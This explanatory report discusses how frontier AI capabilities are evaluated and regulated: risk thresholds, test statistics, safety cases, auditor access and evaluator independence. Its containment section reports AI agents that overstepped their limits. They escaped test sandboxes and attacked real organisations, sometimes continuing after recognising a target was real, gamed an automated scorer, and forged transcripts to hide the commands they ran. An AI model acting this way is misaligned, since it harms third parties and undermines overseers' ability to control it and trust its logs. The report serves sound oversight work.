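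A rule binding every developer would narrow this gap, because competitors would have to wait too. If the delay then cost Alder only $100 million, its threshold would fall to 4 per cent. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI made a similar argument about its own pause in September 2026, citing the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

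### What the formula leaves out

The formula offers only two choices. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* (2012) points out that a court can't find someone 30 per cent liable, but Alder can sell Larch to vetted security firms first or spend another month on tests. Another test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If p is 30 per cent and the threshold is 1 per cent, one more benchmark won't bring p below the threshold, and the money is better spent on safeguards.

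It also treats each model separately. If developers release 40 models a year, each with just under a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, they will release a dangerous one about every two and a half years on average. Regulators might find that total risk unacceptable even if they would accept each release on its own.

People also change their behaviour when they know how officials will decide, which Kaplow considers central to the design of any legal system. A strict threshold for public release might lead Alder to remove hacking material from the training data, but it might also lead Alder to keep Larch for its own engineers, who would get its full benefit without any outside finding.

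The formula stops working for the largest harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) observes that if a release carries even a negligible chance of human extinction, its severity appears to be infinite. The threshold would then be zero, and no developer could release a system if there were any doubt about it. To use the formula, people have to put a finite value on R, even for extinction.

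Some lawyers reject such calculations. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, argued that legal scholars had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials, and that these methods conflict with other important values. This objection is much weaker for a product licence than for a criminal trial, because a licensing decision doesn't send anyone to prison. Kaplan himself explained that judges don't give juries a figure such as 99.5 per cent partly because doing so would amount to approving a certain rate of mistakes. A regulator that published a threshold of 1 per cent would be approving such a rate, but a regulator that required a system to be "sufficiently safe" would also be accepting some rate of mistakes without anyone knowing what it was.

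### What ten attempts can establish

Even if a regulator chose a threshold, evaluators would still have to estimate a probability from test results, and a small number of attempts leaves a lot of uncertainty. One example is UK AISI's test on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts.

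A single completion shows beyond reasonable doubt that Mythos Preview can take over this network, unless the model cheated. Three successes in ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of how often it succeeds. The 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only about one time in 40, as would three or fewer if the true rate were 65 per cent.

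The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). The interval for 6 out of 10 is about 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's interval. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 37 per cent of the time. A rule that applied to models with a success rate above 50 per cent could not reliably classify any of the three from these results.

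Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, so an evaluator could tell that Opus 4.6 got a long way into the network even when it didn't finish.

Now suppose that Larch fails ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is r, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when r is about 26 per cent, so ten failures are still compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. To exclude a rate of r or more with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator needs n failures without a success, where

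n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

For a rate of 1 per cent, n is 299. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a quick approximation of the rate, which for 299 failures is 1 per cent.

Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Yet an evaluator who ran that model ten times would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes. To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with 50 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once, an evaluator would need about 2,900 attempts without a success.

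Real attempts are often not independent. After the first few tries at a bank, its security staff may notice and block the rest. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The 92 per cent figure therefore fits an attacker who tries 50 similar companies once each better than one who tries the same company 50 times.

Running thousands of attempts is expensive, but a large developer could afford it for a flagship model. The AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $500, so 299 attempts would cost about $150,000 and 2,900 would cost about $1.5 million. A developer could not run that many in biology, where each attempt takes a person several weeks in a laboratory.

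These confidence levels also don't give the p in Kaplan's formula. After 299 failures, the evaluator knows that a model with a 1 per cent success rate would rarely fail that many times in a row. To get the probability that Larch has that rate, the evaluator also needs an estimate of that probability from before the test. Suppose the evaluator initially thought Larch was equally likely to have a success rate of 1 per cent or zero. After 299 failures, the probability that it has the 1 per cent rate is about 4.7 per cent. Getting that probability below a threshold of 1 per cent takes 458 failures.

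How sensitive a test must be depends heavily on the starting estimate of how likely a model is to have the capability. If half of all models had it, a test would have to catch about 99 in 100 of them before the chance that a model which failed the test had the capability fell below 1 per cent. If only one model in 20 had it, catching 81 in 100 would be enough. The higher starting estimate is probably more realistic for a new flagship model, whose predecessor may have come close to having the capability.

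### Failures that more attempts won't fix

This arithmetic covers only chance, meaning the variation between attempts under the same conditions. It doesn't cover poor elicitation, which lowers the result of every attempt in the same way, so running more attempts would only make an evaluator more confident in a misleading answer. For example, an evaluator who gave Mythos Preview 10 million tokens, too few for any model so far to finish The Last Ones, could run it 299 times, see it fail every time and correctly report that its success rate at that budget was probably below 1 per cent. The same model finished 3 times out of 10 with 100 million tokens.

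The AI Security Institute's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, tests a model's ability to attack operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. By May, the newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A finding therefore has to name the exact version of the model, since a later version with the same name may be considerably more capable.

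More attempts at the same network also provide no evidence about other networks. Somebody built Alder's 20 practice networks to be convenient to test, so they are not a random sample of the networks Larch might attack. Even if they were, breaking into 9 of them would imply only that the success rate is between about 23 and 68 per cent. The AI Security Institute's estimates for long hacking tasks depend on just six tasks of eight hours or more, and adding a seventh would improve those estimates more than running the first six another hundred times.

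A rule requiring "95 per cent confidence" would therefore control only the part of the error that is easiest to measure. To control the rest, the regulator would also have to specify the token budget, the tools, the range of tasks and the version of the system without refusals, and an evaluator would have to judge whether a cleverer approach might have worked. No formula gives the probability that one would have, so the final figure for p always includes some judgement.

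### "Cannot rule out"

Sometimes a developer has to act when the evidence supports neither conclusion. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use for risky actions, including during training.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is true of any untested model, including a harmless one. The phrase describes the evidence rather than the model, so it means little unless the developer also says how thoroughly it tested the model and how much doubt remains. OpenAI cited Astra's strong performance in early tests as its reason but gave no probability.

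Still, the vague finding was useful because it came quickly. OpenAI needed another 25 days to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold. In that time, Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a second set from 20 more recent ones in a browser's JavaScript engine, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. If a law had required clear and convincing evidence of Critical capability before any precautions applied, Alder in OpenAI's place could lawfully have waited until September, so the law would have required less than OpenAI did voluntarily.

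A developer's lawyers could dispute even the September finding, because one version of the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's published examples involve only a few. This matters little when a company classifies its own model, but it would matter a great deal if a regulator had to prove in court that a model met the threshold, against a company that wanted to sell it.

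Precautionary classification means treating a model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise, which moves the burden of proof to whoever claims the model is safe. OpenAI had done this before Astra. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk.

Who has the burden of proof changes what a developer wants from a test. Alder benefits from weak tests that find nothing if the regulator has the burden, but if Alder has it, it has a reason to pay for tests good enough to remove the doubt. Alder might also decide that testing isn't worth the effort, classify Larch as dangerous and apply the safeguards without testing. Nobody would then learn what Larch can do, which the rule was meant to establish. A regulator could avoid this by allowing precautionary classification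 only as a temporary step and requiring a finding by a certain date.

The classification also doesn't stop a release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, the decision to release it depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI concluded that they were. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, somebody who made 20 would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. That isn't the probability of a successful attack, because OpenAI also runs filters and monitors accounts. To judge the safeguards as a whole, a reviewer needs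 an argument about how the refusals, filters and monitoring work together.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries, including aviation and car-making, have since adopted them. The company that runs the system has to make the argument, so it has the burden of proof.

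An engineer first lists the hazards, or possible sources of harm, and estimates the risk from each by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The engineer then removes the hazards that can be removed, reduces the others and records the remaining, or residual, risk. In Britain, the company must make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it can stop only when the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If another filter for Larch cost $5 million and prevented $4 million of expected harm, Alder would probably still have to add it, but it would not have to spend $400 million for the same benefit.

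The engineer often draws the argument as a diagram in which smaller claims support a main claim and evidence supports each smaller claim. The table shows a simple invented argument for selling Larch to the public. It relies on the safeguards and assumes that Larch can hack.

| Alder's claim | Alder's evidence | What an outside reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| We know how Larch could cause a serious break-in | A list of hazards | Whether the list includes theft of the model, and attacks that Larch starts without any malicious user |
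| Users can't get hacking help from Larch | 2,000 attempts to defeat the refusals and filter, with no success | Who made the attempts, whether they knew how the filter worked, and how different the attempts were |
| We would catch a user who got through | A drill in which monitors caught 18 of 20 staged attacks | Whether monitors also catch attacks that the reviewer stages without warning |
| Nobody can steal Larch | A security inspection | Whether the inspectors tried to steal it |
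| All of this will stay true after release | A plan to repeat the tests | What result would make Alder withdraw the model, and who would decide |

The reviewer also has to check the argument that joins the claims. Suppose a case depends on five claims, all of which must be true, and the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each. If the possible errors are unrelated, the reviewer should be only 77 per cent sure of the whole case. To be 99 per cent sure of the whole case, the reviewer would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each claim.

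By contrast, safeguards that back each other up can be more reliable together than separately. If the filter misses one attack in ten and the monitors miss one in ten of those, only one in a hundred gets past both. But a user who disguises a hacking request as routine maintenance may get past both, and then the second safeguard adds very little. A reviewer should look for such shared weaknesses, because Alder's separate test results for the filter and the monitors won't reveal them.

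Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, find several faults in the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far. In one sketch, the researchers cite evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but never explain why that evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues object mainly that these cases usually begin when the model is finished. Aircraft engineers can support the claim that an engine is safe with decisions throughout its design that made failure less likely, as well as with test results. An AI developer's case should likewise cover what went into the training data and how the company will monitor the model until retiring it. Otherwise it may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that just approves a decision the company has already made.

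They are right that a case based only on final tests is weak, since it has all the problems of proving that a capability is absent. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing, because an engineer can calculate how much force a turbine blade will withstand, but nobody can calculate from the training data whether Larch will be able to hack a bank. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI admitted something similar in September 2026. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development.

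Even if a regulator made safety cases compulsory, somebody would still have to decide when the argument is good enough. OpenAI has written that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until there are such definitions, two competent reviewers could agree on every fact in Alder's case and disagree about whether Larch should go on sale. A useful review would therefore state which claim the reviewer trusts least and what evidence would settle it. For Larch, the least trusted claim might be the one based on 2,000 failed attempts to defeat the filter, if the same five people made all of them.

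## What access, skill and facilities does an outside evaluator need?

Unless a law sets the level of access, Alder chooses how much of Larch an outside evaluator can see. It could offer an ordinary customer account, or open up the model, the training records and the engineers' offices. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access "black-box" when an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. "White-box" access lets the evaluator examine and change everything inside the model. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built, tested and uses the model.

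### From a customer account to the training records

An evaluator with a customer account can ask Larch to break into a practice network. If Larch succeeds, that is already an alarming finding, because any customer could do the same. If it doesn't, its safeguards may be the only thing that stopped it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the system's answers show how it would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that a rigorous audit should include more than black-box access.

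Alder could next switch off the filter and provide a "helpful-only" version of Larch that doesn't refuse requests. The evaluator can then test Larch with both safeguards, with one and with neither, to see how much each contributes. This kind of access made possible the score of 9 networks out of 20.

Seeing the model's written reasoning helps an evaluator explain its failures. Suppose Larch gives up on a network after three steps. The reasoning might show that a tool had crashed, in which case the evaluator could repair it and try again, or that Larch had noticed it was being tested. The score would be the same either way. But the reasoning is an imperfect guide, since Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how they had reached them.

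Permission to train Larch further would let the evaluator look for abilities that prompts alone don't bring out. According to Casper and colleagues, several studies found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety measures. An evaluator who can remove Larch's safety measures this way has less need to trust Alder's helpful-only version. But training requires carefully chosen settings, which a developer may have spent months finding, so the evaluator would also want Alder's code.

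The deepest access to the model itself covers its weights (the parameters) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a request). An evaluator with this access can calculate which changes to a request would push Larch towards a forbidden answer, which exposes weaknesses in the safeguards much better than guessing does.

Activations might also provide some evidence that a model lacks a trait. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nobody can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers than any number of even-handed conversations. It's hard to see an equivalent test for hacking, because hacking draws on knowledge that Larch also needs for ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues also describe the methods as imperfect.

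An outside evaluator can answer some questions only with training records, logs and conversations with staff. One is whether the training data contained the answers to the evaluator's test, in which case a high score would mean very little. Alder's own results would show where Larch came closest to doing something dangerous, so the evaluator could start there instead of repeating Alder's work.

A customer account might therefore be enough to show that Larch can break into networks. To credibly conclude that it can't, an evaluator would probably need the helpful-only version, its written reasoning, permission to train the model further and Alder's own results. Weights and activations matter more for judging the safeguards.

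### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines access, time and methods in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access of the ones below it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
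|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; safety cases; staff from several departments | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
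| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; any process or decision in the company | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, and sites that auditors inspect at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and projected that it would be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

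In one of the paper's sample conclusions for AAL-1, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator who got Larch into only 2 networks might honestly write something similar. Because AAL-1 can miss capabilities that take skill to draw out, a rule that depends on negative findings would need something closer to AAL-2.

The top levels mostly protect against a dishonest company. Inspecting Alder's chips might uncover a secret training run, but it wouldn't reveal anything new about what Larch can do. One AAL-2 check, confirming that the company deploys the model the auditors tested, matters even if Alder is honest. A week after the evaluation, Alder could relax the filter, add a tool or sell a specially trained version to one customer, and the finding might no longer apply.

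Evaluators often get less time than even AAL-1 assumes. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra but received four, and cut down its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, the same number as in the EU's Code. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

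### The people and the money

A full evaluation of Larch would need people with quite different training:

- **Cyber operations:** someone who has broken into networks professionally, and can judge whether the practice networks resemble a bank's and where Larch got stuck.
- **Biology:** someone with laboratory experience, who can tell advice that works from advice that only sounds right.
- **Machine learning:** engineers who can build tools for the model, train it further and notice when a fault in the test caused a failure.
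- **Statistics:** someone who decides in advance how many attempts to run and what each result would establish.
- **Security:** staff who can contain the model and protect its weights, with government clearance if the tests are classified.

Hardly anyone has all these skills, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors. But few specialists are available. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 expert inspectors from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues.

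Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than staff and time. In the earlier two-stage example, 14 models a year went on to a full evaluation. At the paper's prices, those evaluations would cost $4 million to $8 million at AAL-1, and at least $14 million at AAL-2. Heavy computing could add a lot, since the $1.5 million estimated earlier for 2,900 hacking attempts is more than a whole evaluation costs at AAL-1. But a developer that stands to lose $100 million from a six-week delay could easily afford these costs. Hiring two or three complete teams, and getting them the weeks they need, would be much harder.

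### Keeping the model inside the test

An evaluator has to contain a model before knowing what it can do. In 2026, developers, a private evaluation company and a government institute all had trouble doing this.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from an isolated hacking test through a previously unknown software flaw. They also got into an internal OpenAI computer cluster and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A rule that required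 a finding only before public release would not have covered that model.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved a test environment from Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests and helps to run them. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

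The three models behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that this might be the real internet, then talked itself out of it.
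- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that it was real and stopped.

The earliest incident happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. It accepts that it and Irregular could have tested the internet connection beforehand, watched the runs live and read more of the transcripts. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a flaw in the models' goals. That is plausible for the research model, but much less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after detecting the problem.

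Meta has also reported a smaller incident with rogue agents, according to The Indian Express.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The institute ended the tests once it discovered the problem.

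These failures need different remedies. A check before the test would have found Irregular's open connection, but not a flaw in OpenAI's environment that nobody knew about. To guard against unknown flaws, an evaluator needs several barriers and people who watch the runs and can stop them. UK AISI's case involves a harder choice, because cutting off the internet makes a hacking test safer but less realistic. For Larch, the evaluator could run the 20 practice networks with no outside connection and allow internet access only for questions that require it, with a written list of permitted targets.

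Deeper access makes containment more important. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, but evaluators remove those safeguards to measure capability. An outside evaluator who asks for the helpful-only version of Larch should therefore have to show that it can contain Larch at least as well as Alder can.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

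After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, work in its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also used about $400,000 of free computing credits, which is roughly what *Frontier AI Auditing* expects a whole evaluation at AAL-1 to cost.

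METR concluded from the logs that the agents carried out the attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test.

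METR also found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached some milestones that they could not have reached alone. An evaluator who tests one copy of Larch at a time could therefore underestimate what hundreds of copies can do.

A partial set of logs would have served the team poorly. On the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the team learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day. The original plan had been for a single two-day visit.

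Evaluators need to check even full logs, because some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small experiments. Three people couldn't read everything, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied. A larger team could have read more itself, and using another developer's model for part of the analysis might also have helped.

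OpenAI limited what METR could investigate. It set the investigation period, which ended on 13 July, and METR agreed to seven questions. This scope excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

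METR had argued in July that investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, The Decoder reported. Without either, it could establish what the agents did that week and much of their reasoning at the time, but not how training had produced the behaviour. The evidence on training comes from OpenAI's own investigation, which found that models had sometimes been rewarded for getting round broken tools in unintended ways, according to Axios. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The Indian Express that the break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging the incident's seriousness. He is probably right when it comes to a regulator deciding whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

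### Leaks and trade secrets

The developers' strongest objection to deep access is that it could lead to leaks. Someone who copied Larch's weights could run the model without its filter, and a competitor could learn from Alder's training methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, and acknowledges that an auditor who works for several companies might carry information between them. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems. Nothing suggests that the supplier was an evaluator, but outsiders could also reach a model through an evaluator with weak security.

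An evaluator rarely needs a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model remotely but can't copy it. In their comparison, this allows every testing technique that full white-box access does. It is difficult to build a connection that is flexible enough for evaluators but doesn't leak information someone could use to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues called this an open area of research in 2024, and suggested a process for settling disputes over requests that a developer thinks are too risky.

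The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret from Alder, which could otherwise train Larch on them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and UK AISI have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

For now, the simplest solution is for evaluators to work at the developer's offices, as METR did and as nuclear inspectors do. The weights stay where they are, and the developer can issue monitored computers and require confidentiality agreements with penalties for breaking them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Indian Express that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, they can get access to AI systems. But evaluators can work only when the developer lets them in. METR's team could study the logs only on OpenAI's premises, and stayed until ten each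 night to get through them.

Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This is a good argument about trade secrets, which researchers still know after they change jobs. It is weaker for model weights, because a single theft could put a dangerous model permanently beyond anyone's control, and each new person with access adds to the risk.

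Some tests also require the evaluator to handle classified information. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

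The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, which would largely answer Gottheimer's point about clearances. His point about capacity is harder to answer, because the centres would presumably have to compete with Alder for engineers who know how to get the most out of a model like Larch.

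## Who can make findings that others have reason to believe?

An evaluator's independence matters most for negative findings. If an evaluator reports that an AI system can break into a well-defended network, a sceptic can ask to watch it happen again. There is no equivalent demonstration when the evaluator reports that the system can't, so readers have to trust that the evaluator tried hard and would have told them if the system had succeeded.

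Any evaluator can call itself independent, so it helps to ask more specific questions. Suppose Alder pays Rowan, a fictional testing firm with 12 employees, $500,000 to evaluate Larch.

- Who chose Rowan? Alder may have interviewed five firms and picked the most lenient.
- Who pays? If Alder's fees are most of Rowan's income, Rowan can't afford to lose them.
- Who decides what Rowan publishes? Alder could release the good results and keep the bad ones confidential.
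- Who owns shares in whom? Rowan's staff may hold Alder shares from earlier jobs there, or Alder may own part of Rowan.
- Who hires whom afterwards? A tester who hopes to work at Alder next year has a reason not to annoy the company.
- Who can end the work? Alder may be able to cancel the contract halfway through, or simply never call again.

Share ownership among evaluators is likely to be a common problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some people with the right skills will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their equity for some time. Under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, anyone who directly holds shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, should step aside, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations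 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. That rule is clear and easy to check, but evaluators largely wrote the standard themselves, and following it is voluntary.

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting broader minimum conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on what it finds. Rowan meets all these conditions, since Alder owns none of it, buys nothing else from it and pays the same $500,000 whatever the result. But Alder chose Rowan and can choose another evaluator next time, which may be enough to influence Rowan's findings.

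The list also needs a seventh question, which is who decides what Rowan looks for. If Alder writes the question, even a completely honest evaluator can produce a useless finding. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

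### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such conditions change what inspectors report comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

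Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Taking the measurements properly at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably writing down readings they had never taken.

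The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor.
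4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit 29 per cent of the time. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The changes cut the rate to about 6 per cent.

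Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement in the experiment didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This counts against the idea that AI evaluations will be reliable if the evaluators have good character.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants with the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

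The researchers made the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, and Rowan's case illustrates why. Suppose a lenient report on Larch would earn Rowan three more contracts, worth $1.5 million, and there is a one in five chance that somebody repeats the tests. Honesty then pays better only if Rowan would lose more than $7.5 million when caught. A firm with 12 employees probably doesn't have that much to lose. But if someone other than Alder assigns the next three contracts, leniency earns Rowan nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

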